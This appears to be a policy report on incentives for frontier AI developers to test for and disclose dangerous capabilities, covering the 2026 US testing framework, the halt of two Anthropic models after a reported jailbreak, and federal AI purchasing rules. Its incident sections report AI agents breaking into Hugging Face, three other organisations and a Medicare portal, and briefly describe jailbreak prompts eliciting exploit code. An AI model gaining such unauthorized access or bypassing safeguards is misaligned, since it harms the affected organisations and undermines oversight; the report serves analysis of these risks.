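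The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners." The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that a bank or an electricity company, for example, can use the model to fix its own systems before attackers get access to it. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the limited release. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

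The framework does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. A developer worried about either has to take its findings to CAISI or another agency under a separate agreement. The order also does not require developers to take part or to report what they find, so a developer can keep the results of its own cyber tests private.

The order's section on frontier models includes a provision that it cannot be used as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The provision does not limit officials' powers under other laws. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini noted that it does not mention export controls, and thought a model with advanced cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against Anthropic.

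Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and briefed companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September.

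Accounts differ on which companies agreed and to what. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the arrangement. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* noted that the White House had not confirmed which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit a model. Companies may have accepted the framework in principle without promising to submit a particular model.

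The secrecy makes a developer's silence harder to interpret. If a company mentions no government test of its new model, the company may have refused one, the model may have fallen below the threshold, or a nondisclosure agreement may prevent the company from discussing the test. Smaller developers that officials did not brief must decide whether to join a program without knowing its rules.

### What a developer can gain and what it risks

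Government testers may know attack methods and weaknesses that a developer's staff aren't cleared to see. A company can test its model on published software flaws, but it may not know how the model compares with a foreign intelligence service's hackers. The NSA is better placed to judge that, and its assessment could change which safeguards the developer chooses.

Early warning is also valuable because a developer can usually fix a problem more cheaply before release. If the tests go well, the company can publicize the results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers from CAISSI had tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The public has only Anthropic's word for this, but the government agency could easily correct a false claim.

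Cooperation may also earn goodwill. The executive order doesn't penalize companies that stay out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, that those companies may have more trouble winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

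Developers as a group have another reason to cooperate, since a voluntary program that appears to work weakens the case for binding rules. However, a developer that refuses to take part also benefits, so each has some reason to leave the work to its rivals. Some developers may also prefer binding rules. After the June halt, Anthropic wrote that lawmakers should use "strong regulation" to codify rules for government involvement and apply them equally to all frontier developers.

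The most obvious risk is delay. Skadden's lawyers advise developers to allow for the 30-day access period in their release plans, and Wilson Sonsini's lawyers note that the order sets no deadline for officials to respond. The two delays have different effects on the incentive to test. The access period applies only to models that officials have designated as covered, so it adds to D, the cost a developer bears when a test finds a dangerous capability. The wait for a designation affects every developer that asks, including those whose models turn out to be harmless, so it adds to c, the cost of the test. In the earlier example, where one model in ten has the capability, a wait that costs every developer $20 million discourages testing as much as a $200 million delay after a dangerous result. A firm deadline for officials would therefore be an easy way to make the program more attractive.

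A developer may also learn little in return for the access it gives. Officials can withhold their assessment, and because the benchmark is classified, the company has limited ability to challenge a designation it considers wrong. The order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government. A developer that wants firmer protection would need to negotiate a separate agreement.

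The largest risk of taking part is that officials who learn of a danger will restrict the model. The framework contains no promise that information a developer volunteers won't later be used to support an order against it. Staying out doesn't fully protect a developer either. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers point out that the president can still demand information from private companies, as the Biden administration did with AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry.

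### Why the government halted two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

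On the evening of June 11, Amazon gave administration officials a report on a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on June 12 the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

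Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 remained available, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

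Amazon's report clearly set off the halt, but the two sides disagree about why officials went so far. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often clashed with Anthropic, said officials turned to export controls only after chief executive Dario Amodei refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing unusual. When it repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, all eight succeeded. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government had overreacted.

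Other motives are possible. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised the matter with it. Anthropic had also refused Pentagon contract terms over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied any link to that dispute.

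The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic presented its new commitments as voluntary, but it made them while the government was blocking its best products.

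### Whether the halt was a cost of disclosure

Amazon reported the jailbreak, so the government did not punish Anthropic for reporting it. Not knowing about the weakness would not have protected Anthropic either, because an outside company found it two days after release. Anthropic would have been better off finding it first. In this respect the halt strengthens the incentive to test, since it shows how badly a developer can fare when someone else finds the problem.

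The halt also had more to do with a failure of safeguards than with a newly discovered capability. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If weaker models could reproduce the reported behavior, as Anthropic found, officials were probably reacting to what they already believed Mythos could do. Anthropic's public statements had helped form that belief. To that extent, disclosing the capability harmed the company, though officials who had tested the model might have reached the same view without those statements.

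Other developers will draw lessons from the episode whatever its exact cause. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that it could discourage companies from being open with the government. Developers might also conclude that it is safest to act quickly on any warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the halt would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. The episode doesn't show how officials would treat a developer that reported its own jailbreak and was already fixing it, which would be a better test of how they respond to disclosure.

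The restrictions spread beyond Anthropic to OpenAI, which limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release, and another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime." If that policy continues, a developer will gain less by hiding a capability from officials, who will examine the model anyway, but more by using a weak test to persuade them that the model falls just below the threshold.

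Anthropic later tried to limit the government's discretion. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company circulated a bill under which only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would have to show an imminent threat of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. A developer could then share worrying results with less fear of suddenly losing a product, but the high threshold could also protect a developer that had found a serious danger and done little about it.

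### The American and British testers

While the White House built its cyber program around the NSA, the civilian center that had been testing frontier models was losing influence. The center's acronym, CAISSI, now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 8, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, which would pay for two tests a year at the hypothetical price of $5 million used earlier.

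In April 2026, the government hired and fired a director of the center within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

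Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Developers have less to gain from a favorable report if outsiders suspect political influence, and they may hesitate to share an unfavorable result with an office that can also restrict their products.

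Developers have less to gain from voluntary testing now that the reports are no longer published. Customers, insurers and investors have to rely on whatever a developer chooses to quote, and a developer is unlikely to quote criticism. Companies with bad results benefit because they can keep those results private.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's, according to the Associated Press. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Skadden's lawyers describe the British government's role in evaluating models as more institutionalized than the American government's, although testing is voluntary in both countries.

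The two institutes used to publish together. In late 2024 they released joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, which shows that at least two leading developers were willing to let governments publish results about named models. The British institute continued to publish, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that gets past safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system whose safeguards they tested. This finding may have been easier to publish because it embarrassed the whole industry rather than one company. A tester that depends on consent has to consider whether a developer it embarrasses will agree to further testing.

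Neither institute can show how a reluctant developer's model would perform. Developers that offer access may be those most confident in their safeguards or most interested in good relations with governments. British and American test results are therefore better evidence about the models tested than about the industry's willingness to look for dangerous capabilities.

### Capabilities that developers have declared

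Some developers published unwelcome capability findings before any American law required it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as "High" for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI described this as a precaution, because it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

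These system cards are evidence against the simplest version of strategic ignorance. Both companies looked for a dangerous capability and announced an inconvenient answer, even though they could have cited the uncertainty to claim that their models remained below the threshold. But both had already prepared the required safeguards and released their models on the day of the announcement, so D, in the earlier notation, was small. The disclosures don't show what either company would do if a finding meant keeping a finished model off the market for six months.

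Reporting a capability can also help sell a model. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 surpassed every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was both a warning and a good advertisement to anyone who defends a computer network. A developer has less to gain from announcing that its model can help someone make a nerve agent, so a company's openness about cyber capabilities is weak evidence that it would be equally open about chemical weapons.

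Before 2026, developers also sometimes published system cards late or not at all. OpenAI launched its deep research tool in early February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model, and about three weeks later it published a short model card, its name for a similar document. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

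The companies used labels such as "experimental" and "not frontier" to justify holding back documents about models that people were already using. The delays show that developers put product schedules ahead of voluntary publication dates when the two conflicted, though not that they had skipped their tests or found anything alarming. California's law now requires publication at release for the models it covers, so a punctual system card is no longer good evidence of what a developer would do by choice.

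Leading Chinese developers, which operate under weaker rules, seldom publish safety results for specific models. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, counted 857 models that nine of these companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent of the total. For nine of those models, or 1.1 percent of the total, the result was available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

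SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general assurances that a company had tested or safety-trained it. But it accepted many kinds of results, including those on toxic language, privacy, refusals and jailbreak resistance, as well as dangerous capabilities. A model with only a published toxicity score would count among the 31. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of models with published dangerous-capability results that the researchers could find. SemiAnalysis also concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

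The count includes only what the companies published, and they may have tested many of the models privately. It also covers nearly six years of releases, so readers cannot tell from it whether practice has recently improved. The report has no comparable count for American companies. They have published system cards for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would have to count all of their releases in the same way.

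SemiAnalysis noted that China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess a model's capabilities or publish the results. The low figure is consistent with companies disclosing little when the law doesn't require it and customers don't ask for it. It could also have other explanations, such as smaller testing budgets or a belief that most of the 857 models were too weak to be dangerous.

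### Incidents that developers have disclosed

Deciding whether to report an incident is different, because another party may already know about it. The main 2026 cases differ in how long disclosure took and who disclosed the incident first.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and later disclosed its role |
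| Anthropic's models gain unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent gains access to Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August and told the government on September 10 |
| Google's breach | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report |

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack is limited evidence of openness. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it identified its agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Hugging Face's investigators were already reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. However, it later published a detailed account, which exposed mistakes in its own testing that Hugging Face might not have been able to see.

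Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three real organizations' systems during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. These reports are stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to disclose incidents if the affected organizations had not noticed the intrusions. The timing may also have made disclosure easier, because an admission probably harms a company's reputation less when its main rival has just made a similar one.

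The Medicare case is less favorable to OpenAI. The company told the Australian government 10 to 40 days after learning of the access, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days is more than three times the 72 hours that New York's law will allow for reporting a qualifying incident. That law did not apply, and investigators may need time to establish what an agent did. But a government cannot check whether the agent exposed patients' records, or close the route it used, until it learns of the access.

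Google confirmed the breach at least three months after it happened. The dates alone do not show when Google learned of it, so the delay could reflect slow detection or a decision to stay silent. Because the confirmation followed a press report, the case gives no evidence that Google would have disclosed the breach without outside pressure.

Developers may disclose incidents more readily than dangerous capabilities because a victim, a journalist or a leaked log can expose a company that stays silent about an incident. Only a few employees may know about a test result on an unreleased model. The 2026 incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often developers discover a dangerous capability and do not report it.

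To measure how incentives affect reporting, researchers would need to know when developers learned of each finding, including the ones they never published. Investigators with legal powers can obtain some of this information. The closest comparison so far between what a developer knew and what it published is the California attorney general's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about far more loss-of-control incidents than it had reported publicly. Even if his figures are right, they count incidents, and no public source has a similar count of dangerous capabilities that developers found but did not report.

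## Government purchasing requirements

Governments buy AI models, so they can make testing a condition of purchase instead of relying on developers to volunteer. An agency could require in its contracts that developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and hand over the results. To win the sale, a developer would have to supply proof, such as a signed statement, a test report or a certificate from an outside assessor. The agency could check the proof by running its own tests, and could end the contract if the developer had broken its terms.

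A developer that lied would also risk a fraud suit. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a company could be liable for falsely certifying that a model is below a threshold even if it had deliberately avoided finding out. Private citizens can file these suits on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, so a developer has reason to worry that employees who know of a false certification will sue.

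A purchasing condition can also protect people who never deal with the government. Developers generally sell one underlying model to many customers, so a test done to win a federal contract also produces information about the model that hospitals and students use. Airbags are an earlier example. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, ordered about 5,000 Ford sedans with driver's airbags when very few American cars had them, and Ford later offered the airbag to the public. AI developers can limit this effect by selling the government a separate version with different safeguards.

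### The GSA clause from draft to final text

The General Services Administration (GSA) now has a standard clause for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates the first draft to January 2026. GSA circulated another draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, then published a revision on June 17 and took comments until August 3. It issued the final text on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19. Mondaq (2026) reports that GSA narrowed the clause after companies objected that it was too broad.

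| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Any contract in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and directly handles government data |
| Foreign technology | Ban on foreign systems and components | No ban on foreign components | Maximum use of American systems, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
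| Political neutrality | Commercial efforts to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan | Detailed, mandatory duties | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected security incident | Any incident affecting companies that handle government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

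Most of the final clause protects the government's data. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, contractors must keep that data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends and not train models on it without permission. They must report material violations of the clause and security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model to comply with a foreign government's request or rules.

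The clause also requires traceability. If a system reasons in several steps, retrieves documents or takes actions, the contractor must give the government a summary of the steps the system recorded. This summary could help officials investigating an incident reconstruct what the system did. The clause does not require the contractor to explain the model's internal reasoning.

Contractors must also give notice at least 30 days before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that they have seven days to tell the government if a change weakens the model's safety guardrails. The government may also run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses.

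### The missing dangerous-capability test

The clause does not appear to require any tests for dangerous capabilities or results from such tests. The March draft contained no such requirement, and detailed summaries of the final text by FedScoop, Legal 500 and MeriTalk mention none.

The government's right to assess a model's safety comes closest to a test for dangerous capabilities. An agency could use it to ask a model about pathogens or software exploits. But in the March draft the right covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users," so testers would have questioned the model with its safeguards on and learned little about its underlying ability from a refusal. Automated questioning also leaves out much of the work of eliciting a model's capabilities. A better test could keep the draft's rule that the government's benchmarks were government data, which contractors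 could not use for training. Under that rule, a developer would have had trouble preparing a model for the benchmarks.

Under the March draft, agencies could also request documents, including system cards and information about a system's risks, but only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures." A developer that had never tested for a capability would have had nothing to hand over. By June, GSA had added an exception for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The most specific request for test information in the final text concerns bias. Contractors must still provide testing methods on request if they relate to "unbiased AI principles," the administration's term for truthfulness and political neutrality (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

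The notice requirements leave similar gaps. If better elicitation reveals that a model already in government use can help somebody make a nerve agent, the seven-day notice does not apply, because the developer has not changed the model or weakened its guardrails. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have triggered the 72-hour notice either, unless it affected a model used under the contract and put government data at risk.

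One provision of the March draft could have weakened safeguards. It gave the government a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred refusals based on the contractor's "discretionary policies." Filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens often enforce such policies, so developers might have had to switch them off, although the draft did not require retraining the models. Fewer refusals could have helped government testers measure a model's abilities, but the draft gave the license for ordinary government use.

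### Other federal, state and foreign purchasing rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to buy and use AI. Its April 2025 guidance requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. This category covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. The tests check whether a system works for its intended task. For example, an agency buying software to sort benefit claims has to check how well it sorts them, but has no reason to check whether the underlying model can write code for a cyberattack.

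OMB added a memo on language models in December 2025. Depending on how an agency plans to use a model, it may ask the vendor about red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), safety filters and evaluation results, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The evaluations the law firm lists measure bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. Lawfare criticized the administration for giving existing contracts "a free pass."

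The public cannot easily tell what testing precedes a purchase. After GSA made xAI's chatbot Grok available to agencies, the Tech Policy Press opinion article *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* called on OMB to publish any safety tests or risk assessments behind the decision.

Earlier federal guidance came closer to asking for dangerous-capability results. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB encouraged but did not oblige agencies to require the results of testing and red teaming when buying generative AI, particularly "dual-use foundation models." The administration defined these models partly by their potential to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. But the guidance's examples of risk were misleading, discriminatory or unsafe outputs. The Trump administration replaced the guidance about a year later.

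Defense purchasing has focused on how AI is used and secured. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress had told the department to develop security standards for AI that contractors build or host. Those standards protect models from theft and tampering, which makes a capable model less dangerous but does not reveal what it can do.

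No state or foreign government appears to make a dangerous-capability test a condition of purchase. California requires its agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before they buy it, and in March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop vendor certifications on illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. European public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses that follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing. These clauses concern the system's intended purpose. The act itself requires the most capable models to be evaluated, whether or not a government is buying them.

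### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law did not yet adequately cover the surveillance AI made possible.

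Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label associated with firms influenced by foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

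The dispute also hurt the government. In June, Nextgov's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA, which is responsible for judging which models have dangerous cyber abilities, had lost access to Mythos 5, one of the most capable models.

GSA released its March draft shortly after the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls it. The draft's license for any lawful purpose closely resembled the Pentagon's demand and would have extended it to civilian agencies. However, GSA had circulated an earlier draft in January, so the dispute cannot be the only reason for the clause.

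In this case the government used its purchasing power to remove a developer's restrictions. This changed which company got the work more than it changed Anthropic's policy, because a rival was willing to sign. The dispute may also have made developers more cautious about what they tell government customers. Anthropic had said its models were too unreliable for a particular use, and it lost federal business after insisting on that limitation. A developer might hesitate to volunteer a worse finding to the same customer. However, the dispute was about permitted uses, and the Pentagon has not punished a company for reporting the results of a dangerous-capability test.

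### How much a federal contract can change a developer's decision

The $200 million defense contracts are among the largest publicly known federal purchases from frontier developers. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so its contract would have supplied about 1 percent of that revenue even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount within a year. The company's revenue has at least doubled since, which would reduce the share to half a percent or less.

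Civilian agencies have paid much less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The companies presumably hoped for later business, but they would lose almost no immediate revenue if such a contract were terminated. When an order is terminated for cause, the final GSA clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the model at 25 percent of the order, or 25 cents on a $1 order.

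In the earlier worked example, a developer needed more than $18 million to make a thorough test worthwhile. A government contract would have to provide that much in profit, because the developer also has to pay to serve the contract. If the government spent the full amount of a $200 million contract, a developer with a 10 percent profit margin would earn $20 million, which is just enough. This assumes the government would certainly withhold the contract from a developer that had not tested properly. If officials would notice inadequate testing only half the time, the contract would have to earn the developer more than $36 million in profit.

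The outcome also depends on what the government does when a model fails. If it bought only from developers whose models passed, a developer with a 10 percent chance of failing would expect $18 million from the same contract and would be indifferent to testing. For a model with a 50 percent chance of having the capability, the contract would have to earn $70 million to close the gap if the developer could keep it after adding safeguards, or $140 million if it depended on passing. A purchasing condition therefore gives developers the least incentive to test the models that most need testing, especially if the government rejects every model that fails.

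Profit from a federal contract could more easily cover a test than the delay that may follow. The $20 million profit would pay for four thorough tests at $5 million each, but only a tenth of the $200 million cost of delay and safeguards in the example. The agency would probably get a quick test unless it could tell a thorough one from a quick one.

The government also has leverage over a company's other customers. A supply chain designation can force defense contractors to stop using a model in their military work, and some may drop it altogether to avoid managing two systems. Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 sales. Anthropic was seeking an injunction when it made this forecast, but even a small fraction of that loss would exceed the profit on the original contract. Federal business can also bring indirect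 benefits, including in some cases the government contractor defense against lawsuits.

### What happened with defense cybersecurity

The Pentagon has already spent almost a decade trying to make suppliers prove their compliance with security requirements, which is expensive to achieve and easy to claim. Defense contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information had until the end of 2017 to meet 110 requirements, such as controlling who can log in to a network. The Pentagon mostly took their word that they had. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the requirements, including basic ones on passwords and multifactor authentication.

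From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves and file the result with the Pentagon. A perfect score was 110, and a company that met none of the requirements scored −203. In a 2024 survey of about 300 defense contractors, only 4 percent said they were fully prepared for an outside assessment, nearly seven years after the original deadline. Merrill Research ran the survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits from alarming results. A company can also meet most of the requirements without feeling fully prepared. Even so, the figure suggests that signed promises had not produced full compliance.

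The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks. The Pentagon began developing it in 2019 and started putting it into contracts in November 2025. Contractors can assess themselves for the least sensitive work. For most work involving more sensitive information, they will need a certificate from an accredited assessor. Contractors choose and pay the assessor, which raises questions about the assessor's independence. The Pentagon scheduled the certificate requirement to start on November 10, 2026, with full implementation two years later.

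The Pentagon estimated that the program would cover about 221,000 companies and that about 77,000 of them would need an outside certificate. Fewer than 1,000, or roughly 1 percent, had one when the contract rule took effect. Most had no immediate need for a certificate, so lacking one did not mean a company was insecure, but the supply of assessments still had to grow considerably. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment would cost roughly $100,000, far less than the $5 million assumed for a dangerous-capability test.

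Fraud cases have supplied some of the missing enforcement:

| Company or university | Settlement | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements |
| MORSECORP (2025) | $4.6 million | Left an inflated security score on file |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4 million | Failed to meet security requirements on a system used for defense work |
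| Georgia Tech (2025) | $875,000 | Submitted a false security score |

People with inside knowledge started all four cases. The settlements were smaller than the $18 million gap in the AI example, even before accounting for the chance that nobody would report the fraud. A frontier developer with a $200 million contract could in theory owe far more, because the law sets damages at three times the government's loss, but these cases give little reason to expect courts to award such sums routinely.

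The MORSECORP case is the closest parallel to a developer hiding a test result. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired said the true score was −142. The company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The outside assessment gave MORSECORP accurate information but also created strong evidence against it. Without the consultant, the company might have kept its score of 104 for longer, though it would still have faced some risk of liability because the law also covers reckless disregard.

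Assessors check contractors against a fixed list of 110 requirements, and they can inspect a login system to see whether it requires a second password. An assessor of dangerous-capability testing has to judge whether testers tried hard enough to find something that may not exist. It would therefore be even easier for a frontier developer than for a contractor to comply only on paper, unless government testers could repeat at least some of the work.

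The current GSA clause relies heavily on documentation. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists subcontractors' attestations and records of the contractor's own checks among the ways to demonstrate compliance. Such evidence may be adequate for data storage, where an assessor can inspect the system later, but it would reveal very little about how thoroughly a model had been tested.

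### Objections to using the purchasing lever

The most obvious weakness of purchasing requirements is the government's small share of the market. A developer with enough private demand can give up federal sales, and the figures above suggest it would do so before accepting a long delay to its main product. The requirements could have more influence if other large buyers copied them. A bank or hospital chain has little leverage and less expertise than a federal agency, but it could require the same test report at almost no extra cost to the developer.

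The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, argued in April that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban* quotes a similar warning from ITI, a technology trade group. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June revision, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it.

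These groups had an interest in exaggerating the danger, and many of their complaints were about political neutrality, open-source components and the breadth of the clause. GSA changed all three but kept its central requirements. A testing condition limited to frontier developers, which already run many of the tests, would also spare the small resellers for whom paperwork is most expensive. Losing a supplier is still a serious risk when only two or three companies make the best models, as the NSA's loss of access to Mythos 5 shows.

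Purchasing rules can also change with each administration, and faster than statutes. GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that stays in effect until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. One administration encouraged agencies to ask for red-teaming results, and the next prioritized political neutrality over them. Developers may be reluctant to spend years preparing for a test that the next administration could drop. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that even the reduced final clause leaves officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor."

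A purchasing requirement can survive changes of administration. The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began in Trump's first term, survived a long revision under Biden and entered contracts in Trump's second term. It had support in Congress, and both parties shared its purpose. A dangerous-capability requirement might attract similar support if it covered weapons and cyberattacks and left political content to other rules. Congress could make it more durable by putting it in a statute.

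### What an effective clause would require

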